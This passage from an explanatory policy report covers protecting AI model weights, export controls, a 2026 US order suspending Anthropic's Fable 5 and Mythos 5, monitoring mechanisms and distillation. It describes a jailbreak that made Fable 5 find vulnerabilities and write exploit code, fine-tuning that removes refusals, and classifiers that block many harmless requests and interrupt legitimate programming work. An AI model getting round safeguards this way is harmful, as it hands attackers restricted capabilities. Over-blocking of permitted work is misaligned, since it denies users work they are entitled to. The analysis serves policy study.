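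Customer traffic also complicates limits on outgoing data. English text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so 10 GB is about 2.5 billion tokens, and a popular service may well produce more than that in a day. A single cap for the whole company would cut off its customers. It makes more sense to set strict limits on the connections to the stored weights and to design the customer connection so that it carries only the model's answers. RAND reports a heated debate in which some experts considered output limits an extremely useful tool that need not disrupt legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and severely disruptive.

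Anthropic said it expected its limits to become low enough over time that removing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems. The limits evidently weren't that low yet in May 2025.

### Which attackers developers prepare for

Anthropic introduced these limits as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that its policy requires for more capable models. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic also lists controls on which software staff computers can run and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. It says the security measures protect weights against non-state attackers, but does not claim that they would stop an intelligence service.

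On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from what the ASL-3 security standard has to withstand. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insider threats in general, so the amended standard falls somewhat short of it. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the change, because outsiders can see which attackers the company has not prepared for.

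*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for reaching SL5, appeared in May 2026, when SL5 was still at the stage of written requirements. The standard is meant to be easy to update and to keep developers productive, which addresses the most controversial measures in RAND's upper levels, those that reduce productivity the most.

We can learn little from the known leaks about how well these measures work. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. One is Meta's LLaMA. The other involves Mistral AI, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked. He said an employee of an early customer was responsible. In both cases, the weights had left the developer's storage before they leaked.

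The lack of a well-known break-in is not very reassuring, however. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know about never become public.

### What California and the EU require

A developer that spends more on security slows its own work, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. That is a reason to regulate security, and legislators in California and the European Union have begun to do so.

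California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

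SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer could describe measures typical of SL2 and comply, as long as it carried them out. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer would probably not have to report the theft.

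The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce it from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. As written, this requirement is broader than the standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025, although the code lets developers decide how capable those insiders might be.

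The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. This is sensible, since guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can legally download a better model. But it also means that as open-weight models improve, developers have to protect fewer closed ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

American export controls work through a list of goods, software and technology, each with a code. A company may need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a listed item abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added a code for model weights, 4E091. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, justified this mainly by the danger that advanced models would help people develop weapons of mass destruction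 or carry out cyberattacks.

Under this rule, an American developer that wanted to send a new model's weights to a foreign company would first have had to work out how much computation had gone into training. The code covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, states that BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

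The threshold started at 10²⁶ operations but could rise. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempts any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model. If a Chinese company had published a model whose abilities would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reproduce, American developers could have exported without a licence closed weights trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability would have been difficult to determine, since it falls as training methods improve. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a particular model was exempt.

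The developer would then have had to check whether the weights were public, because the code covered only closed weights. Under a separate clause, the security conditions for approved data centres did not prevent the intentional publication of weights. According to Perkins Coie, a closed model built from an open-weight one needed a licence only if its developer had done more than a certain amount of further training.

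The developer of a covered model needed a licence for any destination, unless an exception applied. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS would presume approval for the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presume denial for all other destinations. Companies based in the favoured countries could often receive weights without an individual licence. They could also store them elsewhere if the facility met the rule's security conditions, though not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

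US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Applied strictly, this might have forced developers to get a licence before a foreign engineer could open a model's weights. The rule mostly avoided this by exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries, whatever the employee's nationality.

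The rule also covered models that no American had trained. It treated a data centre rather like a factory, with advanced chips as major components and weights as the product. If the chips were subject to American export law, so were the weights, even when a foreign company had trained them in a third country. This made the rule very broad, since American export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. Fine-tuning or quantising such a model abroad did not exempt it.

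AGORA's copy of the rule also includes a warning to American cloud companies about customers based outside the favoured countries who rent computers to train a covered model. Because weights are digital, BIS saw a substantial risk that such a customer would export them without a licence, and said the cloud company could then be guilty of aiding the violation. The company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans.

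The security conditions made limits on outbound data a legal requirement. A facility storing covered weights had to work out how much data each interface legitimately needed to send, and limit it to that rate. If the whole file could get out through an interface in six months or less, that interface could allow only particular tasks, such as running or fine-tuning the model. A 1.4 TB file would take six months to get out at about 7.7 GB a day. Facilities would have had until 15 January 2026 to comply.

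These controls were never tested. Most of the rule's requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also promised to issue a replacement later. Rescinding the rule removed the only control-list entry BIS had written for model weights, and a replacement that covered only chips would not restore it.

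### Whether the exemption for published weights defeated the rule

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the weight controls largely symbolic. A developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one company in an embargoed country could have legally published them for everyone, including that company.

This exemption is a real gap if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile users, but it is less useful to a developer looking for a way around the rule. A company that sells access to a closed model would give up much of the model's commercial value by publishing the weights to reach a single foreign customer. The exemption mattered more for companies that had other reasons to publish, and the rule imposed almost nothing on them. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argues more broadly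 in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China's support for open models takes advantage of this.

A more basic limitation of the rule was that a licence requirement doesn't stop thieves, because they don't apply for licences. The rule would have protected against theft mainly through its storage conditions, which BIS could have imposed on American developers' foreign data centres without controlling exports to anyone else. Even there, the conditions on output rates might have mattered more than which country the data centre was in.

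### Do valuable secrets always leak?

Plenty of evidence supports Howard's view that determined people would get hold of a powerful model's weights. RAND lists serious breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. States also spend large sums on breaking in. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of North Korea's spending range from $400 million to $800 million.

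A high price for each break-in deters a state less than it may seem to. An unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or discover, but an agency that already has one can use it against many targets. RAND therefore warns that an additional attack can cost far less than developing one from scratch.

Because a single success is enough, the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

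But the same arithmetic shows why imperfect security is worth paying for. If better security cuts the chance of success per attempt to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to about 18%. Attackers also give up, get caught or choose easier targets, and most are far less capable than a leading state. The warning that "secrets always leak" is fair for a top-priority operation by the best intelligence services, but it overstates what a criminal gang could do against a developer at SL3.

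How far stolen weights spread depends on who steals them. A state has good reasons to keep them secret, because publishing them would reveal the theft and give its rivals the same model. A criminal might sell copies or post them online. Security that stops criminals but not the strongest states could therefore prevent the widest spread, though the developer's government would face a rival with the same model.

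Delaying theft is useful because closed weights only need protection until an equally capable model can be downloaded. Both the EU code and the Diffusion Rule reflect this. A cap that delays a thief by 140 days helps a lot if open-weight models take a year to catch up, but much less if they take three months.

A competitor may also catch up without stealing the weights, for example by distillation or by stealing ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, points out that these techniques are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on a few of them in a short conversation. Limits on outbound data won't prevent that. However, a competitor that has learned a technique still needs chips and money for the training run.

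## Controlling access to models that stay on the developer's servers

A developer that offers only hosted access keeps some control over how customers use the model, as well as over its weights. It can log or refuse requests and tighten the rules when it discovers a problem. It can also withdraw the model from all customers at once. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models on government orders, three days after releasing them.

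### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. AI researchers were then debating which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane thought this framing overlooked that a model is both information, in a file that people can read and copy, and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building.

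Publishing only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot, which still gave offensive replies. Shevlane concluded that any amount of information that is enough for the good uses of such a technology is also enough for the bad ones.

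Structured access needs controls on use and controls on modification. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model giving medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Modification controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to remove the restrictions. These controls are hard to enforce when the model runs on a user's own computer, but they take little extra work with hosted access because the user has no copy to modify.

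OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of controlled access. OpenAI approved users before they could use the model and set safety standards for the applications they built on it. Shevlane notes that OpenAI did this for commercial reasons as well as out of concern about disinformation. The commercial reasons are useful because they lead developers to keep their weights private even when no law requires it. But a company that earns money from every customer also has a reason to turn few away.

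### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems, and offered Fable 5 to everyone else.

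Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block the model from answering if a request or a reply looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It also required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for attacks it had missed, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

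Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards were not perfect. It expected people to find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government heard about the researchers' report within days of the model's release.

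The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known.

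At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied anywhere in the world, including to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

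Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, and it switched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off for everyone. As R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, people register for these services with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality, and they can hide their location with a commercial VPN. Even a passport check would not have settled every case, because a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States doesn't count as a foreign national under these rules. Many people also use a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised the law firm's clients to check internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that might be sending requests to the models on behalf of foreign staff.

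On 26 June, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes some sense, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

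The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

### What the shutdown prevented

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the order kept almost none of these particular capabilities from attackers in the nearly three weeks it was in force. But Anthropic has the most to gain from these results, and the government has not published its own evidence.

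Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. However, the new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sets out two theories of when a government should step in. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if it gives adversaries something they can't already get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence depends on this theory. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough reason to restrict a model, even if adversaries can get the same capability elsewhere. The second theory could justify controls on nearly every leading model, but it is easier to administer, and Hoefer takes seriously the argument that a government which waits for proof may act only after the capability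 has spread too far to be recalled.

This argument is weaker for hosted models. A government that restricts one a week late can still cut off access, although the week of misuse could be serious. The main exception is that a rival may have used that week to collect outputs for distillation. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this with the company.

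### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

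What counts as the export is obvious for chips but not for hosted models. Rozenshtein considers in turn whether it is the weights, the model's answers or access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly, though there are many of these. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70%. Some of them will be citizens or permanent residents, so a nationality rule would exclude a smaller share, but it could still exclude people needed to fix the fault the government was worried about.

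A model's answers might also count as exports. American export law covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item, whether a person or a model wrote it. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article in Just Security, argues that the company running the model is the exporter and could be liable under the civil rules even if a user jailbroke the model. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons technology. Each model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category, although nobody checked that the information was correct by building anything.

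This theory is fairly convincing as law, but a provider could hardly comply with it. Deciding whether one document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location. A model would have to make the same decision in seconds, about a reader who may be lying. The theory also doesn't match Lutnick's order, which restricted two named models rather than answers on particular subjects.

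That leaves access, which is what the order restricted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that access counts as an export. The deemed-export rule covers only the release of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

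The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives it some of the original's abilities. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code that people mostly can't read. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If sharing object code isn't a release even though someone could laboriously extract the source, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers a release.

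Lutnick's choice of legal provision was also odd. He restricted all foreigners under a section on military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. BIS's code for model weights might have been a better basis, but the administration had rescinded the rule that created it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose product depended on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion's lawyers, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, describe the case as being about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence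 or process. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so *Legion Legaltech v. United States* did not settle whether access is an export.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law probably doesn't cover such use.

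### Approving customers and dividing capabilities

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same thing. On 26 June, OpenAI released it as a preview for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI described this more gently, saying it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had "shared" their participation with officials. The difference matters because approval would let the government veto customers, which gives it much more power than seeing a list of them.

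Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. But OpenAI agreed to its restrictions two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to switch off its best models, so it had a fair idea of what might happen if it refused. OpenAI also told the government that such reviews were not sustainable.

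Approving customers by name avoids the problem that caused Anthropic's shutdown. A provider can check 20 companies it has contracts with, and each company can check its own staff. The provider can't check millions of people this way, so approval works only while the model has few users. An approved user can also pass the model's answers on to anyone, as R Street noted about Americans under the Fable order.

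The alternative is to release the model widely and hold back only its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra's public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets its full hacking abilities. Most customers lose little, but the restriction works only as well as the classifiers that enforce it. A jailbreak that would be harmless in a weak model could give a stranger the restricted version's abilities.

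Someone also has to decide which abilities to hold back and who gets them. Shevlane expected people to object that structured access gives developers too much power, and suggested that governments or other bodies could decide instead. In June, the US government made such a decision, and Anthropic complained that the process was neither fair nor transparent. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) worries instead about the role of companies. If the law regulates use, companies have to monitor customers and judge their intentions, which makes them gatekeepers for a strategic technology they are also trying to sell.

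### How ready the controls are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready such controls are, motivated by a gap in existing law. The EU's AI Act and similar rules count only training computation, but a model can also gain ability from extra computation while it runs, for example by trying a problem many times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation while it runs.

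Ansari divides 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring records what a model is doing, verification gives outsiders reason to trust those records, and enforcement limits what the model does. Ansari gives each mechanism one of four ratings, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May 2026.

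| Category | Examples in production | Deployable now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting tokens, tracing requests to an account | 4 of 6 | Classifying workloads from a model's internal activity; measuring energy per request |
| Verification | Signed records of an agent's actions, reports of capability tests | 4 of 7 | Proof from secure hardware or cryptography of which model produced an answer |
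| Enforcement | Access control, output filters, rate limits, off-switches | 7 of 7 | None |

The total of 15 out of 20 is encouraging if the provider is honest, but the missing verification mechanisms are the ones a regulator would need most if it didn't trust the provider. For example, one existing mechanism records the region to which a provider routed a request but doesn't establish which machine did the work.

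A "deployable" rating means only that at least one major provider already runs the technology the mechanism would need, not that the mechanism would satisfy a regulator or withstand an attack. The ratings cover only commercial providers, not models that people run themselves.

They are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The weighted agreement score, which counts near misses as partial agreement, is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The unweighted score is 0.53. In both disagreements the second rater was one step more cautious, and Ansari's final table rates both mechanisms as deployable. If the second rater was right, the number of deployable mechanisms is 13.

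Ansari then assesses each mechanism against 12 types of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company deploying the model, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds on it. Output filtering is adequate against two of the 12 types, partly effective against five and inadequate against five.

The favourable ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, because the deployer runs the machines, writes the logs and can switch off the filters. Hosted access gives a government a good deal of control over a criminal who uses Anthropic's service, but almost none over a hostile government that runs a model in its own data centre.

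Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, such as its trained refusal of dangerous requests, even on a cooperative company's servers. Controls outside the model can survive, so a provider that lets customers fine-tune can still check their accounts, limit their usage and filter the model's outputs. Customers would have to take the weights elsewhere to escape those controls as well.

Ansari also compares these controls with controls built into chips, which Ansari covered in an earlier paper. A "conditional substitution principle" describes when controls on inference can replace controls on hardware. A provider's logs, for example, can't replace a check on the hardware if the provider is the one under suspicion.

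### Customers who leave for open-weight models

Restrictions on hosted models also give people a reason to stop using them. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a company that makes AI music software, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 had made him see open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs another AI company, said that anything built on one leading model is much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. CEPA points out that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, the people for whom Anthropic had designed Mythos 5's limited release.

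The day after the order, the Chinese competitor Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised them as available across borders, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They say the timing was no coincidence. The advertising may have been a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before anyone knew of Lutnick's letter.

On OpenRouter, the combined share of usage held by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. Dawn reports this alongside the restrictions, but the restrictions began only in mid-June, so most of the fall probably had other causes. One possible cause, which the article mentions, is the rising cost of closed models. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they may well switch sooner than a bank or a hospital would. The restrictions probably sped up a change that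 was already happening, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Switching to open models might get harder if the most capable ones disappear. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if models at the level of Mythos are dangerous, China won't want them to be open either.

For now, someone who switches from Fable 5 to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 avoids the classifiers, the 30 days of records and any possibility of a shutdown. This hardly matters to a music company, but a hacker has far more reason to want to avoid these controls, and gives up only the difference in ability between the two models.

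## How long a capability stays contained

The gap in ability between a closed-weight model and the best downloadable one shrinks whenever a developer publishes a better open-weight model. Even if Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights perfectly secure for ten years, outsiders would still get a model with the same capabilities once another developer built and published one.

A file of model weights stays contained as long as nobody copies it, but a capability, such as finding serious flaws in web browsers, stays contained only until someone willing to share it develops it another way. A competitor can train on the closed model's answers, or wait until it can afford to train a comparable model itself. The premise that governments can't contain the creation of models is more convincing for a capability than for a file, but it leaves open how long containment lasts.

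### Distillation

A developer can distil a competitor's model using only its answers, without access to its weights. The developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains. For example, a developer that wants its own model to write better programs asks the competitor's model mostly for programs.

Much distillation is legitimate. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and published them, and OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models. The dispute is about competitors who distil a model without permission. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described this as a breach of the terms of service, which makes it a contractual violation.

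Step-by-step reasoning is the most sought-after capability. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, calls it the most expensive capability to build and the one in which American laboratories have the clearest lead.

### The February 2026 allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Each developer wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, programming or using software tools.

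Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might well reach. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and seeing that many sent similar requests aimed at the same narrow skills.

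Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Customers can therefore start distilling a hosted model almost as soon as it goes on sale, unless the developer can identify the ones doing it.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It describes this evidence but doesn't publish it. Anthropic also has a policy interest in these claims, because it supports export controls on chips and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

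However, Toner notes that OpenAI and Google have also accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. According to an article in Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Chinese developers distil American models, but it is less certain how much distillation has contributed to their own models.

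### How much distillation explains

Just Security also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that distillation is part of the reason Chinese models have progressed so quickly. Kyle Chan's testimony to a House committee in April 2026 is compatible with this view. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, and he pointed to published Chinese research that American researchers recognise as innovative.

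A rough calculation supports Chan. If the average answer in MiniMax's campaign was 2,000 tokens long, which is only a guess, 13 million answers would total 26 billion tokens. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens. A developer still needs chips and engineers to train a capable model on other text before the collected answers are much use. But distillation can shorten the later stages, when the developer teaches the model to reason and use tools.

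In the most prominent recent accusation, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and K3 launched on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. That could be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to train a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, from scratch.

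Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against misuse. This is plausible because a competitor who wants programming skill has no reason to collect examples of Claude refusing requests, and the classifiers that monitor Claude's conversations stay on Anthropic's servers. The new model may have its own safeguards, but users can remove them if its developer publishes the weights.

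### Cheaper training

A capability would spread even without distillation, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a simple model. A developer spends money on computing operations, and those operations produce a certain level of performance. Better chips increase operations per dollar, and better training methods increase performance per operation.

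A given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect). A large developer reaches a new capability first. Later a mid-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large developer has moved on to something better.

Big developers can therefore stay ahead while their old capabilities spread. They may even increase their lead, because they keep raising their budgets and have stopped publishing many of their methods. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

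A lead in performance matters less once further gains stop being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, smaller developers could catch up. A lead may also be useless for defence if the task favours attackers. For example, a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

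Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ training operations today, and that better methods divide the requirement by *g* each year. Then:

operations needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ

years until a tenth is enough = log 10 ÷ log *g*

If efficiency improves threefold each year, the requirement falls to 10²⁵ operations after about 2.1 years; if it improves sixfold, this takes about 1.3 years. By then, a legal threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would miss new models with the capability. The price of training falls faster than the requirement because chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with the slower rate of efficiency improvement, this would bring the training run to about a twentieth of today's price after 2.1 years.

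Estimates of the rate vary widely. Pilz and colleagues collect several, mostly for image classifiers. Data from the research organisation Epoch AI allow a more recent comparison. Epoch estimates training compute and combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with less than a sixth of the training operations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

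| Level of performance | Period | Fall in cost | Improvement per year | Time to fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 2012–2019 | 97.7% fewer operations | 1.7 times | 4.3 years |
| Image classifier with 93% accuracy | 2012–2022 | Operations halved every nine months | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023–2024 | 84% fewer operations | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
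| GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | 90% lower price, by one company's claim | 3.2 times | 2 years |
| Image classifier with 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | Over 99% lower price | 3.8 times | 1.7 years |

The estimates based on price include the effect of cheaper hardware, so they overstate the improvement from methods alone. A sixfold rate per year is faster than any of these estimates, though most of them are for old systems.

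Some recent models seem to have caught up much faster than any of these rates would allow. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on the ECI (148 against 150), with an estimated eleventh of the training operations. Training methods can hardly have improved that much in that time. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot is one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation. It may also be easier to catch up on benchmarks than in real work.

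### How far behind open-weight models are

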